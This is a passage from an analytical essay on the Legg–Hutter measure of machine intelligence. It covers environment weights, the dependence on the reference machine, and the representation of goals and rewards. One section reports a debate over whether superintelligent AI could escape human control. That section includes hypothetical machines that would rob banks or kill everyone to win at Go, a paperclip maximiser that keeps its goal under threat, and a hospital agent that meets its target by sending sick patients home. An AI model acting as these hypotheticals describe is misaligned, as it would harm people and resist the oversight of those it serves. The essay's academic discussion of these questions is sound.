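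Unequal weights don't have to favour simplicity. Giving 1110 four times the weight of 1111 would avoid the tie just as well, and would reward players who expect every pattern to break. So Legg and Hutter need to justify their particular weights, not just show that they are unequal. Not all versions of the measure avoid the tie, either. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, adapted the measure to finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, and proved a no-free-lunch result for that version.

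### How much complex environments count

Under the universal prior, an environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, or about $10^{-301}$. A single text message can hold slightly more than 1,000 bits. A program that simulated a courtroom, with its language, laws and people, would surely be far longer, so the courtroom would have a far smaller weight.

Suppose a machine leads a person by 0.001 on simple environments. To catch up, the person would have to get full marks, and the machine zero, in about $10^{298}$ environments of 1,000 bits each. Nobody could list that many human activities, so the machine could fail at cooking, cross-examination and a million others and still rank above the person.

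Even a score close to the maximum doesn't guarantee success at a particular task. Someone could alter a program almost as good as AIXI so that it stops seeking reward if its first fifty rounds match those of one cooking environment. As with the buddy environments, fifty irregular rounds carry very little weight, so the change would usually lower the program's score by only around $10^{-30}$. Nobody would build such a program on purpose, and a system that learns well in simple environments will usually learn something in complex ones too.

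Samuel Alexander claims in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that environments above 100 bits hardly affect an agent's score. This claim is harder to judge because it concerns the combined weight of those environments.

Consider a family of copying games, in which the environment shows the agent a string of 0s and 1s and then rewards it for typing the string back. A program for such a game needs some fixed instructions, which are the same for the whole family, followed by the length of the string and the string itself. With a standard code for whole numbers, the Elias delta code, it takes 16 bits to state that the length is 1,000. Leaving aside the fixed instructions, one game with 1,000 digits therefore weighs about $2^{-1016}$. But there are $2^{1000}$ of these games, one for each string, and together they weigh $2^{-16}$, or about 1/65,000. Adding up the games of all lengths gives these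 shares:

| Length of the string | Share of the family's weight |
|---|---|
| 128 digits or more | 1/8 |
| 32,768 digits or more | 1/16 |
| About 2.1 billion digits or more | 1/32 |

The total weight falls off extremely slowly as complexity rises, as it does for objects in general. About $2^{n-K(n)}$ objects have a complexity of at most n, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n itself. K(n) is never much more than the logarithm of n, so the number of environments grows almost as fast as the weight of each one shrinks.

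The total weight of the environments above 100 bits depends on the length of fixed instructions like these, which depends on the reference machine. If the instructions for the copying games take 10 bits, the games with 128 digits or more weigh about 1/8,000 in total. That is small compared with the whole scale, but it is around $10^{26}$ times the weight of a single 100-bit environment, and there are many other families of environments. Alexander's claim may be true for some reference machines, but it isn't true in general.

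These environments have weight together, but no single one is important. Almost all copying games of the same length weigh about the same, so knowing one of the strings in advance gains an agent practically nothing, while a good memory helps in all of them. If agents had to guess the strings without seeing them, they would all score almost the same, because the no-free-lunch result applies again when the weights are almost equal. General abilities, such as remembering a great deal, therefore raise an agent's score on the complex part of the sum, while knowledge of any particular thing adds almost nothing. This puts people at a disadvantage, since so many of their skills depend on knowing a particular language, trade or place.

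### Whether Occam's razor justifies the weights

Legg and Hutter chose weights that reward agents for using Occam's razor. That choice makes sense only if using the razor is intelligent, and there is a mathematical reason to think it is.

Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s that comes from a program of 1,000 bits. It starts with a list of all the programs that could be generating the sequence, each with the weight $2^{-K}$. At each step, it adds up the weights of the programs that predict each digit, picks the digit with the larger total, and then crosses out the programs that were wrong. Whenever the agent makes a mistake, at least half the remaining weight was on the wrong digit, so it crosses out at least half. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after $m$ mistakes at most $2^{-m}$ is left. But the agent never crosses out the true program, which has a weight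 of $2^{-1000}$, so it can't make more than 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence continues.

No real agent could predict this way, because the weights are incomputable. The limit on mistakes doesn't require the sequence to be simple, but it rises with the sequence's complexity. Any other weights that a program can calculate would lower the limit by at most a fixed number of mistakes, however complex the sequence. Genewein and colleagues describe the universal prior as mathematically motivated and not arbitrary, citing the result that this way of predicting makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments. But that average uses the universal prior itself, so the limit on mistakes is better independent evidence.

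In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome measuring intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in a wide range of environments, but reject Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. They find "simplicity" vague and think people interpret it very differently. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. In their view, science suggests that simplicity and complexity coexist, as when particles combine into galaxies, molecules into mammals, and individuals into firms and nations.

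The complaint about vagueness applies to the razor as people usually state it, but Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The galaxies are not much of a counterexample either. A short program can produce something enormous and intricate, and chance events don't make it longer, because it only has to state their probabilities. A universe with simple laws could therefore count as a simple environment however many galaxies it contained. (Singling out one particular firm in it would take many more bits.)

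The objection that simple hypotheses are not more likely to be true is stronger, and Dominitz and Manski's subject, missing data, shows why. They report that more than 40 per cent of people fail to answer questions about income in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. Suppose that exactly 40 per cent don't say whether they earn more than a certain amount, and that half of those who do answer say yes. The true share could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, and surveying more people in the same way won't narrow the range. Arguably the simplest hypothesis is that the people who didn't answer are like those who did, which would make the share 50 per cent, but more answers couldn't confirm that. An agent that started out preferring this hypothesis would go on preferring it, and the limit on mistakes wouldn't help, because the agent would never find out if it was wrong.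 Dominitz and Manski favour weaker assumptions that give a range, because they think stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

Dominitz and Manski also discuss Sterkenburg's 2025 defence of Occam's razor. He argues from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from samples, that preferring simple hypotheses is a good means to an end even if the truth is not simple. They accept that simplicity can be clear and relevant when comparing algorithms that need different amounts of computation, but they don't see how the razor helps with decisions more broadly.

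Sterkenburg's defence and the limit on mistakes both give an agent reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, but neither explains why an examiner should give simple environments more weight. An agent that uses the razor can also learn complex environments if they contain patterns, so an examiner could reward success in those instead. The weights are therefore part of Legg and Hutter's decision about what to call intelligence. Someone more interested in success in the actual world could reasonably choose other weights.

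### Weighing environments differently

The least radical change is to account for running time. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* notes that the formula still measures intelligence when the set of environments is more restricted, and suggests restating it with the Speed Prior, a weighting by Jürgen Schmidhuber that also considers how long programs run. Legg and Hutter suggest the Speed Prior too, along with a similar measure by Leonid Levin in which each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit of program length. An environment that takes a million times longer to compute then counts as about 20 bits longer, which makes its weight about a million times smaller. They find this intuitive, since people wouldn't usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. Including running time also makes complexity computable. But an artificial puzzle that runs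 quickly would still weigh vastly more than a courtroom.

Alexander's more drastic proposal treats environments as voters, each of which supports the agent that earns more reward in it. The election is decided by a free ultrafilter, a mathematical rule that determines which sets of voters are large enough to win. No finite set is large enough, so if each environment votes once, the finitely many environments of 100 bits or fewer have no influence on the result. This removes the bias towards simplicity, but the rule isn't usable in practice. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can specify one, and different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently.

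None of these changes addresses the complaint that most environments in the sum have nothing to do with real life. Alexander thinks it is debatable whether an environment should count if the agent will never encounter it. He imagines a world chess champion trapped on the sinking Titanic, who will almost certainly never play again, and asks whether the champion's skill at chess is still part of his intelligence. Alexander says either answer is possible, and chooses to count the skill.

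The AI researcher Ben Goertzel chose to emphasise the environments and goals that an agent really has to deal with. Legg and Hutter quote his earlier definition of intelligence, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". In 2010, in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, he proposed a measure with one set of weights for environments and another for goals. Leaving out his treatment of time, it is

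$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g},$$

where ν is the weight of the environment μ, γ is the weight of the goal g in that environment, and V is how well the agent achieves it. Goertzel calls this pragmatic general intelligence, and an agent has it only relative to a particular choice of weights.

The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with three environments, the generalist scored about 0.094 and the specialist about 0.017. If we give the most complex environment a weight of 0.8 because it is a job that people need done, and give the other two 0.1 each, the generalist scores 0.28 and the specialist 0.82.

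Some program would still score above every human with weights like these, because the lookup-table proof works for any weights, as long as people sometimes make mistakes in the situations that carry weight. That program might not be the one that wins under the universal prior. But it would do better than people, on average, at things people care about, so it would be much easier to accept that the program had surpassed them in the sense that matters.

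Real-world weights have a drawback: someone has to choose them. Legg and Hutter based their weights on computation to avoid defining intelligence by the standards of a particular culture or species. They criticise human intelligence tests for covering only the abilities that people consider important, and a score based on human concerns would have the same limitation. It might also shift as those concerns changed, much as IQ shifts with the group the publisher uses to calibrate the test.

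Genewein and colleagues mention that readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad could similarly count only tasks of "current and future human interest", but they warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees of optimality. For example, suppose the list has only ten tasks, each of which takes 1,000 bits to describe. A predictor given the list could give the ten tasks equal votes and would make at most three mistakes before identifying the task. A predictor that starts with every computable possibility, as AIXI does, has a limit of 1,000 mistakes. That limit still holds when only the ten tasks count, but AIXI is no longer the best agent for them.

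For the same reason, Genewein and colleagues say that a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network with its training method, may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to overtake it only as the set becomes broader, and only if AIXI has first received the same training data. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest, and a program could have a very high Legg–Hutter score without meeting that requirement.

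They also suggest a softer version that would make tasks of human interest more probable without excluding the rest. One way is to choose a reference machine on which familiar environments have shorter programs. An AIXI defined for that machine would again have the highest possible score, but the ranking of the agents below it might change.

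## How the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking

The definition of the Legg–Hutter score doesn't specify which reference machine to use. There are infinitely many universal computers to choose from, and the choice can determine whether a person ranks above or below an AI system.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The fixed limit on how far two reference machines can disagree about complexity is called the invariance theorem, and its proof is short. Suppose U and V are universal computers. If we put the translator that makes U behave like V in front of V's shortest program for an object x, then U will produce x too. So

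$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

where c is the length of the translator. It is the same for every x. A translator in the other direction gives a similar limit, with its own constant.

The constant hardly matters for large objects. If the translators between two reference machines are each 500 bits long, a file with a complexity of a billion bits on one machine has a complexity within 500 bits of that on the other. The constant also matters little for long-run prediction. If a predictor works by crossing out wrong programs, changing the reference machine raises the limit on its mistakes by at most a fixed number. Leike and Hutter conclude that compression and prediction work with any reference machine.

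An intelligence score is more sensitive because complexity is in the exponent of each environment's weight. Ten extra bits, fewer than it takes to store two typed letters, divide that weight by 1,024. If the translators between two reference machines take 10 bits in each direction, an agent's score on one machine can be up to 1,024 times higher or lower than on the other. The theorem guarantees the order of two agents only if one scores more than about a million times (1,024 × 1,024) as much as the other. No score is above 1, so the lower agent would have to score less than about a millionth. Even an agent that acts at random should usually score higher than that, because some simple environments reward any agent, whatever it does.

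### A person and an AI change places

Suppose there are only two environments, a puzzle and a conversation. A person does fairly well at the puzzle and very well in the conversation. An AI is excellent at the puzzle and poor in the conversation. Which environment counts as simpler depends on which of two reference machines we use.

| Environment | Complexity on the first machine | Complexity on the second machine | Person's value | AI's value |
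|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 3 bits | 6 bits | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Conversation | 6 bits | 3 bits | 0.9 | 0.3 |

On the first machine, the puzzle has a weight of 1/8 and the conversation 1/64. The person scores 0.6/8 + 0.9/64, or about 0.089, and the AI scores 0.9/8 + 0.3/64, or about 0.117, so the AI is ahead. On the second machine, the weights are swapped. The person scores 0.6/64 + 0.9/8, or about 0.122, and the AI scores 0.9/64 + 0.3/8, or about 0.052. The AI now scores less than half as much as the person, although the person, the AI and the environments are all unchanged.

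Each complexity moved by only three bits, but an even smaller change could have reversed the ranking. The AI leads by 0.3 in the puzzle and the person leads by 0.6 in the conversation, so the person ranks higher whenever the conversation has more than half the puzzle's weight. This happens when the conversation is less than one bit more complex than the puzzle, and the two tie when it is exactly one bit more complex.

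Programming languages differ in a similar way. A language with built-in commands for drawing grids needs few instructions to describe a puzzle, and one with a built-in dictionary needs few to describe a conversation. Either language can do whatever the other can, but the programmer has to write out the missing parts. A dictionary takes up millions of bits, so measured complexity could differ between real languages by far more than three bits.

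The bias can also cover a whole class of environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* describes a contrived reference machine that gives unfairly high complexity to all environments that begin with an odd-numbered observation. Under that machine, an agent that excels when the first observation is even and fails when it is odd would score about as well as an agent that always excels.

The full score covers infinitely many environments, but the choice of reference machine can still reverse the order of two agents. If two agents respond differently to the same history, and later rewards still count, each has a buddy environment in which it does better than the other. A reference machine can give one of these environments a one-bit program and make all the other programs much longer, so that the agent that does better in that environment ranks higher overall. So for any person and any AI that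 differ in this way, there is a reference machine that ranks the person higher and another that ranks the AI higher.

### How far the scale can be distorted

Leike and Hutter also prove that the choice of weights can move AIXI almost to the bottom of the scale, or nearly any agent almost to the top.

They use "universal prior" more broadly than $2^{-K}$, to mean roughly any weighting that a program can approximate from below, that gives every environment some weight, and whose weights add up to at most 1. Such a prior remains universal if we move 99.9 per cent of the weight to a single environment and share out the remaining 0.1 per cent in the old proportions.

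To put AIXI near the bottom, they give most of the weight to an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", where the agent gets full reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets none. AIXI has to start with some action, say "left", so they make left lead to hell and every other action lead to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that goes right once and then does nothing scores at least 0.999. AIXI goes left because it was built for the old weights, and a version built for the new ones would have gone right.

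Requiring the universal prior to be symmetric would be reasonable and would defeat this trick. A symmetric prior gives each environment the same weight as a twin with inverted rewards, so whatever an agent loses by going left in one, it gains in the other. Leike and Hutter mention that such a prior can fix the score of a purely random agent at 1/2. Symmetry wouldn't settle whether puzzles or conversations should count for more, though.

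They also do the reverse, leaving the scale alone and changing the prior that AIXI uses to make decisions. To build what they call the dogmatic prior, they pick any policy that a program can follow, such as always standing still. They then give most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent stands still, but never gives reward again once the agent moves.

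AIXI can't find out that this threat is false while it stands still, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations. Suppose the threshold in the construction is 0.01. AIXI then remains about 99 per cent sure of the threat and expects less than 0.01 of the maximum future reward from moving, so it won't move as long as it expects more than 0.01 from standing still. If the chosen policy scores near the bottom of the original scale and the threshold is low enough, this AIXI will score near the bottom too.

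A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the correct answer whatever it guesses, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In Leike and Hutter's example, a game gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted binary digit. A policy that gets every third digit right averages 1/3 per digit. So does an AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy, though it could average 1/2 by tossing a coin. The threat fails only if AIXI ignores all rewards after the next one.

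The dogmatic prior can also be used to measure intelligence. The best agent under that prior behaves almost exactly like the chosen policy, so the policy must score close to the maximum. This works for any policy that a program can follow. Leike and Hutter point out that even "do nothing" can get as close to the maximum intelligence score as one likes.

They also construct a universal prior under which every agent gets the same score, as long as only a limited number of rounds count. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, 0 and 1. The reference machine reads the first 100 digits of any program as a list of the rounds in which to flip the agent's action, then runs the rest of the program normally. All the lists have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of 0s and 1s. A person, AIXI and a tossed coin therefore tie.

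These results weaken claims about particular AI systems more than they weaken the claim that some program must outscore every human. Under every universal prior, programs can approach the maximum score, but in an endless game no computable policy reaches it. So if a person's behaviour is computable, some program will outscore her on any reference machine. But a different machine may require a different program, and on some machines the winning program might do almost nothing.

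If only a limited number of rounds count, the claim can fail, because everybody can tie and then no program outscores anyone. Leike and Hutter also show that, for any policy, there is a universal prior under which each of its actions is the only best one. Under that prior, a program could match a person who followed the policy, but it could not beat her. The argument that mistakes keep people below the maximum therefore requires a reference machine under which those mistakes aren't the best actions.

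### Excluding unnatural machines

Excluding unnatural reference machines would rule out the most extreme cases, but the puzzle and conversation example requires only a modest difference between two machines. Excluding them would also require a definition of "natural" that isn't just a matter of taste. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and hope that their results will help others find a natural one.

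In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, the mathematician Markus Müller tries to remove the dependence on the choice of reference machine. He illustrates the problem with an ordinary universal computer and a string of a million digits produced by tossing a coin. The string almost certainly has no short program, so the computer gives it a weight of around $2^{-1,000,000}$. He then defines a second computer that prints this string if its program is 0. If the program begins with 1, the second computer ignores the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary computer would. It is also universal, but it gives the string a weight of at least 1/2.

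Müller noticed that the strange computer can imitate the ordinary one with one extra digit, while the ordinary one needs about a million digits to imitate the strange one. This suggests that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. He therefore imagined a random walk among universal computers. Once a computer has read a digit, it responds to the rest of its input like some other computer, and the walk moves to that computer. The strange computer turns into the ordinary one as soon as it reads a 1, but the ordinary one hardly ever turns into the strange one. If the share of time the walk spent at each computer approached a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the computer was.

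The walk doesn't settle down. Müller constructed an endless series of universal computers, each likely to turn into the next. The probability of moving to the next computer approaches 1 so quickly that a walk that enters the series may never leave. He compares the construction to a computer virus. The walk does settle down for some restricted sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set.

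Müller also found a more general obstacle. Suppose a rule swaps the strings that computers print, so that the string for one object now stands for another. Applying the rule to a whole set of computers produces a set that works just as well, and nothing about how the computers imitate each other shows which naming is correct. He argues that this ambiguity will prevent anyone from finding a privileged machine. The argument is less rigorous than his theorem about the random walk, but it applies directly to the example with two environments, where the second reference machine could be the first with the codes for "puzzle" and "conversation" swapped. Müller's later paper *Law without law* (2017) picks an arbitrary universal machine and relies on the limited difference between machines.

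Another proposal, originally Hutter's, is to require short translators between the reference machine and some standard machine. This would exclude Müller's strange computer, because the translator in one direction is about a million bits long. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the length of the translators for their own unnatural machines. In the table, U is an ordinary machine, K(U) is the length of its shortest program for imitating itself, m is the number of rounds that count, π is the policy that the dogmatic prior protects, and ε is its threshold.

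| Unnatural machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody ties | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

With 1,000 rounds, running U on the machine where everybody ties takes 1,000 extra bits, so a strict limit would exclude that machine. The machine with the dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. "Do nothing" is a very simple policy and 0.01 is a simple number, so running that machine on U takes few bits beyond K(U) and a constant. Running U on that machine takes only 7 bits if the threshold is 0.01. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the proposal merely moves the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

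In 2007, Legg and Hutter conceded that the choice of reference machine can change a ranking, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example by its number of states and symbols. They mentioned an early version of Müller's work but said that no elegant solution had yet been found. A size limit would exclude machines with a million random digits built in, but it would still leave a choice among small machines. Counting states and symbols also favours one style of computer over others that can compute the same things.

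Shortly after this concession, the same paper says that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". This is hard to accept, because someone has to choose the reference machine, and that choice determines how much each kind of problem counts, much as the testers' culture and values do in ordinary intelligence tests.

Legg and Hutter also expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent machines. This is plausible for an agent that does well almost everywhere. If the AI in the example had scored 0.9 in the conversation as well as the puzzle, it would have led on both reference machines. But they didn't prove this, and it doesn't cover agents with uneven abilities. A change of weights matters most when comparing two uneven agents, and humans and AI systems may both be uneven. Legg and Hutter suspect that people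 are quite specialised, and Genewein and colleagues say that the abilities of actual AI systems may be "jagged" compared with those of humans.

A more drastic solution is to replace the score with a standard that doesn't depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that explores more than AIXI does. BayesExp meets one such standard, because its average shortfall from the best it could still achieve shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the reference machine. But an agent can also meet this standard by walking into a trap where nothing it does can earn much, because it then does as well as its situation allows. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it knows will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous. And because the standard concerns only the very long run, it can't rank a person against an AI after any particular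 number of rounds.

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that people often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, because a translator has a fixed length, but that it may be more than "a theoretical nuisance" in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor or agent on it. That may produce a useful system, but someone has to decide which sources are interesting, so it doesn't provide a neutral scale for comparing the system with people.

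### Whether separating software from hardware is the mistake

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) attributes the trouble with AIXI to a wider mistake about software. He writes an AI's performance as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ is whatever interprets it and $f_3$ is the world in which it pursues its goals. AIXI is the best choice of $f_1$ only for a suitable $f_2$, so Bennett considers any claim about the performance of the software alone to be subjective. He calls the mistake computational dualism, after René Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. In Bennett's view, AI researchers similarly imagine a software mind controlling a hardware body, when software is only a configuration of hardware.

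This is a fair criticism of anyone who calls AIXI optimal without specifying a reference machine. It applies less well to the Legg–Hutter score, which measures an agent's behaviour, because that behaviour already includes any effect of the interpreter. If the same program acted differently on two computers, it would count as two agents with two scores. The score depends on the reference machine because it sets the environments' weights. In the example, the person's rank changed as much as the AI's did, though she isn't obviously software running on anything.

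Bennett's alternative treats a mind as part of its environment. He begins with the possible states of the world and a finite vocabulary of facts about them, such as all the facts that concern one computer. A task consists of some incomplete descriptions and the completions that count as correct. A policy is a statement that narrows down the possible completions. When several policies fit the known examples, Bennett chooses the "weakest", the one that allows the most completions, whereas AIXI would favour the simplest. He cites a proof that no other rule of this kind learns from fewer examples if all tasks are equally likely. This gives him what he considers an objective upper limit on intelligence.

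However, the limit holds only for a fixed vocabulary, and any set of facts can serve as one. A vocabulary with a hundred facts about conversations and three about puzzles produces far more tasks about conversations, so conversations get most of the weight if every task counts equally. Bennett defends equal weights by arguing that unequal ones would imply that the environment prefers some goals to others. But the number of tasks of each kind depends on the vocabulary, so a ranking of people and AI systems by the share of tasks they can learn could change with the vocabulary, much as the Legg–Hutter ranking changes with the reference machine.

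## What the score assumes about goals and about the people being scored

A person's score assumes that a number sent by the environment represents her goal and that her behaviour follows one fixed rule. Both assumptions are easier to accept for a program than for a person, and both would remain even if everyone agreed on a reference machine.

### Where the reward comes from

Legg and Hutter include goals in their definition because nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent that wanted nothing. They have the environment set the goal through rewards, because an agent with a built-in goal would have only that one. But, as in research on animals, a tester who can only hand out rewards can't easily tell whether a subject has failed to solve the task or failed to work out what the task is. Someone who presses the wrong button for twenty rounds may be bad at the puzzle or may not have realised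 that there is one.

Legg and Hutter also have a deeper doubt about where rewards come from outside artificial games. The rules of chess can set the value of a win, but they concede that the universe "does not have any notion of reward for particular agents". When someone touches a hot stove, her own nervous system interprets what has happened and produces the pain. Perhaps reward should therefore be part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For a definition, they think it is enough to leave this system inside the environment.

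That does little harm when the agent is a program, because a programmer can make it pursue whatever number it receives. A person already has goals, and the tester can't replace them. She sees a number on a screen and decides how much to care about it. The bored player who pressed 0 after several hundred rounds lost reward from the environment, but breaking the monotony may have mattered more to her. The formula includes only the environment's reward, so a low score can mean either that she couldn't find the best action or that she didn't want to take it. A tester could bring her own reward closer to the environment's by paying her for each point, though the second hundred dollars may matter less to her than the first.

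### Whether a number can express every goal

Legg and Hutter use a number for the goal, which is common. Dominitz and Manski describe decision theory as starting from a specified objective that assigns a real number, one on the ordinary number line, to every combination of action and circumstances. Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real numbers can't represent some goals.

His argument uses a basic property of real numbers. If every number in an endless series exceeds the one before by at least some fixed amount, say 0.01, the series eventually passes any given number. There could be an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and one further song significantly more beautiful than all of them. If every significant improvement has to earn at least 0.01 more, the rewards for the series will eventually pass the reward for the best song,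 however large that is. So no set of rewards can faithfully represent how the songs compare in beauty.

Beauty may not work like this, but Alexander also gives an example from medicine. Researchers who train programs to plan cancer treatment want the program to put avoiding a patient's death above everything else. An infinite penalty for death breaks the usual algorithms, so they have to pick an arbitrary finite one. But with any finite penalty, the program will accept a small enough risk of death in exchange for another benefit. If a death loses 1,000 points and relieving pain earns 1, the program will accept a 1 in 2,000 risk of death to relieve pain. Patients and surgeons accept small risks like this too, so medicine may not be a clear case either.

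Alexander's most secure example is mathematical. Adding to the standard axioms of arithmetic the statement that they never lead to a contradiction gives a stronger theory, because Gödel proved that this statement can't be proved from the axioms alone. Repeating the step gives an endless series of ever stronger theories, and we can then write down a theory stronger than all of them. An agent rewarded for the strength of the theories it wrote would face the same problem as the songwriter. Alexander admits that the task is contrived, but thinks a machine with general intelligence should at least be able to attempt it.

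Alexander uses an example with two buttons to argue that a very large finite reward cannot replace an infinite one. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives a reward only on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th press and so on, but each of those rewards is infinitely valuable, so the agent should always press blue. Suppose a programmer replaces the infinite reward with 1,000,000. After the 1,048,576th press, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and the red button would give more in that time, so the agent wrongly switches to red. The programmer could prevent this by making the blue rewards grow, but only because she already knows that blue is the right choice.

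Ordinary numbers can rank the songs correctly, with rewards of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and 1 for the best. An agent would then choose correctly between any two songs. But the gaps between rewards shrink. The rewards for the twentieth and twenty-first songs differ by less than a millionth, so the agent would hardly wait or take a risk to get the better one.

In another way, the problem is wider for the Legg–Hutter score than for the systems Alexander discusses, because Legg and Hutter also cap the total reward at 1. If each significant improvement must add at least 0.01, the total can include only 100 improvements. A collector who values every new stamp as much as the last has an ordinary goal, but the score can't represent it faithfully beyond the hundredth stamp.

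This counts against the idea that the score covers all goals, but some program could still outscore every human, since the proof works with whatever rewards the environments give. Alexander adds that intelligence itself might be like the songs. If so, one machine could be significantly more intelligent than another and have almost the same score. He offers this in reply to Legg and Hutter, who had complained that people who called their work obviously flawed never gave a concrete reason.

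The repairs would greatly change the measure. Alexander suggests telling an agent which of two actions is better instead of giving it a number, but then the formula would have no numbers to average. He also considers number systems that include infinite quantities. He thinks John Conway's surreal numbers are the most promising of these, but he hesitates to call them practical.

### Judging goals

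Whatever the number system, the formula never requires the agent to consider whether its goal is a good one. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made this criticism in 2021, while examining a well-known argument that AI threatens humanity. The argument combines the claim that superintelligent AI could escape human control with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon object that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. The first concerns general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, including ethical reasoning, while the second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has. They quote Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of the instrumental kind.

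Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that the machine might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances. They don't suppose that it might think that killing everyone is bad, or that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because they see no reason why a machine that can work out what is relevant to winning wouldn't also consider whether winning is worth it.

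In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine can consider such thoughts but has no reason to accept them. To an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "bad" means "leading to fewer wins". If killing everyone wouldn't affect the number of wins, then "killing everyone is bad" is false by the machine's standards, so an intelligent machine would reject it.

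The same applies when a machine reflects on its own goal. Häggström describes one that wants as many paperclips as possible and is wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it will normally keep the goal it has. It might change if a stronger machine threatened to destroy it and offered 10¹⁷ paperclips for its cooperation, but it would still be deciding by the number of paperclips. Häggström can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. He suggests that people's readiness to change their goals may be a symptom of confusion about what they want. He leaves open whether there are moral facts that hold whatever an agent's goals are. If there are, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover them and perhaps act on them.

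This is a good defence of the warning about AI, because a machine needs only instrumental intelligence to be dangerous. It gives less support to the claim that a higher score means greater intelligence in the sense that matters. Suppose two agents manage a hospital and receive reward for every bed they empty. One sends sick people home, while the other objects that the target is bad and keeps treating them. The first gets the higher score, though most people would say the second has better judgement.

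A defender could add an environment that rewards the complaint. But then whoever wrote the environment has decided which goals are good, and the agent is again pursuing the reward it receives. To score agents on their judgement of goals, an examiner would need a standard for goals, and people disagree about such standards far more than about who won a game of Go. Legg and Hutter had reason to leave such judgement out of a measure meant to favour no culture. Because it is left out, someone who counts good judgement as part of intelligence can accept that a machine has a higher score and still deny that it is more intelligent.

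*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from goals for a different reason. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals and people, but it doesn't show that engineers couldn't build a system that learns equally well for any goal. If the argument is right about people, it affects how they would do in Legg and Hutter's environments, because they would learn best about things they need and from signals like those their ancestors received.

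### A tune in three forms

Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. A tester who used only lights would underrate them, and testers can underrate people in the same way.

One possible test uses a repeating eight-note tune with only four pitches. In each of 100 rounds, the player presses one of four buttons to predict the next note, and earns 0.01 if she is right. With two binary digits for each note, the tune might be written as 0001101110010000. When played aloud, it climbs three steps, comes back down and repeats the bottom note, and many people could hum it after hearing it twice. It looks like a hill when shown as a row of bars on a screen, but has no obvious pattern when shown as an unbroken stream of 0s and 1s.

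Suppose that the player guesses at random until she knows the tune and always gets it right after that. With invented figures for how long she takes to learn it, her results are:

| What the player receives | Notes before she knows the tune | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 16 | 0.88 |
| Bars | 32 | 0.76 |
| Binary digits | 80 | 0.40 |

A program that needs 40 notes to detect the repetition gets 0.70 every time, because it works on the same digits in all three cases. The player scores higher than the program with sounds and bars, and lower with digits. The environment and its weight stay the same, but the device that connects her to the environment changes, and the formula has no term for it. Strictly speaking, the formula scores a person together with a loudspeaker or a screen, so she has a separate score for each device.

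Psychologists have a similar problem. Legg and Hutter recount that David Wechsler considered Binet's tests too verbal, and so unfair to deaf people and to anyone who didn't speak the language of the test well. His own tests also include non-verbal tasks. A tester could likewise try several devices in each environment and take the person's best result. That would be fairer, but it is hard to know how much help to allow, because a device can solve part of the problem for the person. For example, a screen that started a new line after every eighth note would almost reveal the answer.

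### A person as a fixed policy

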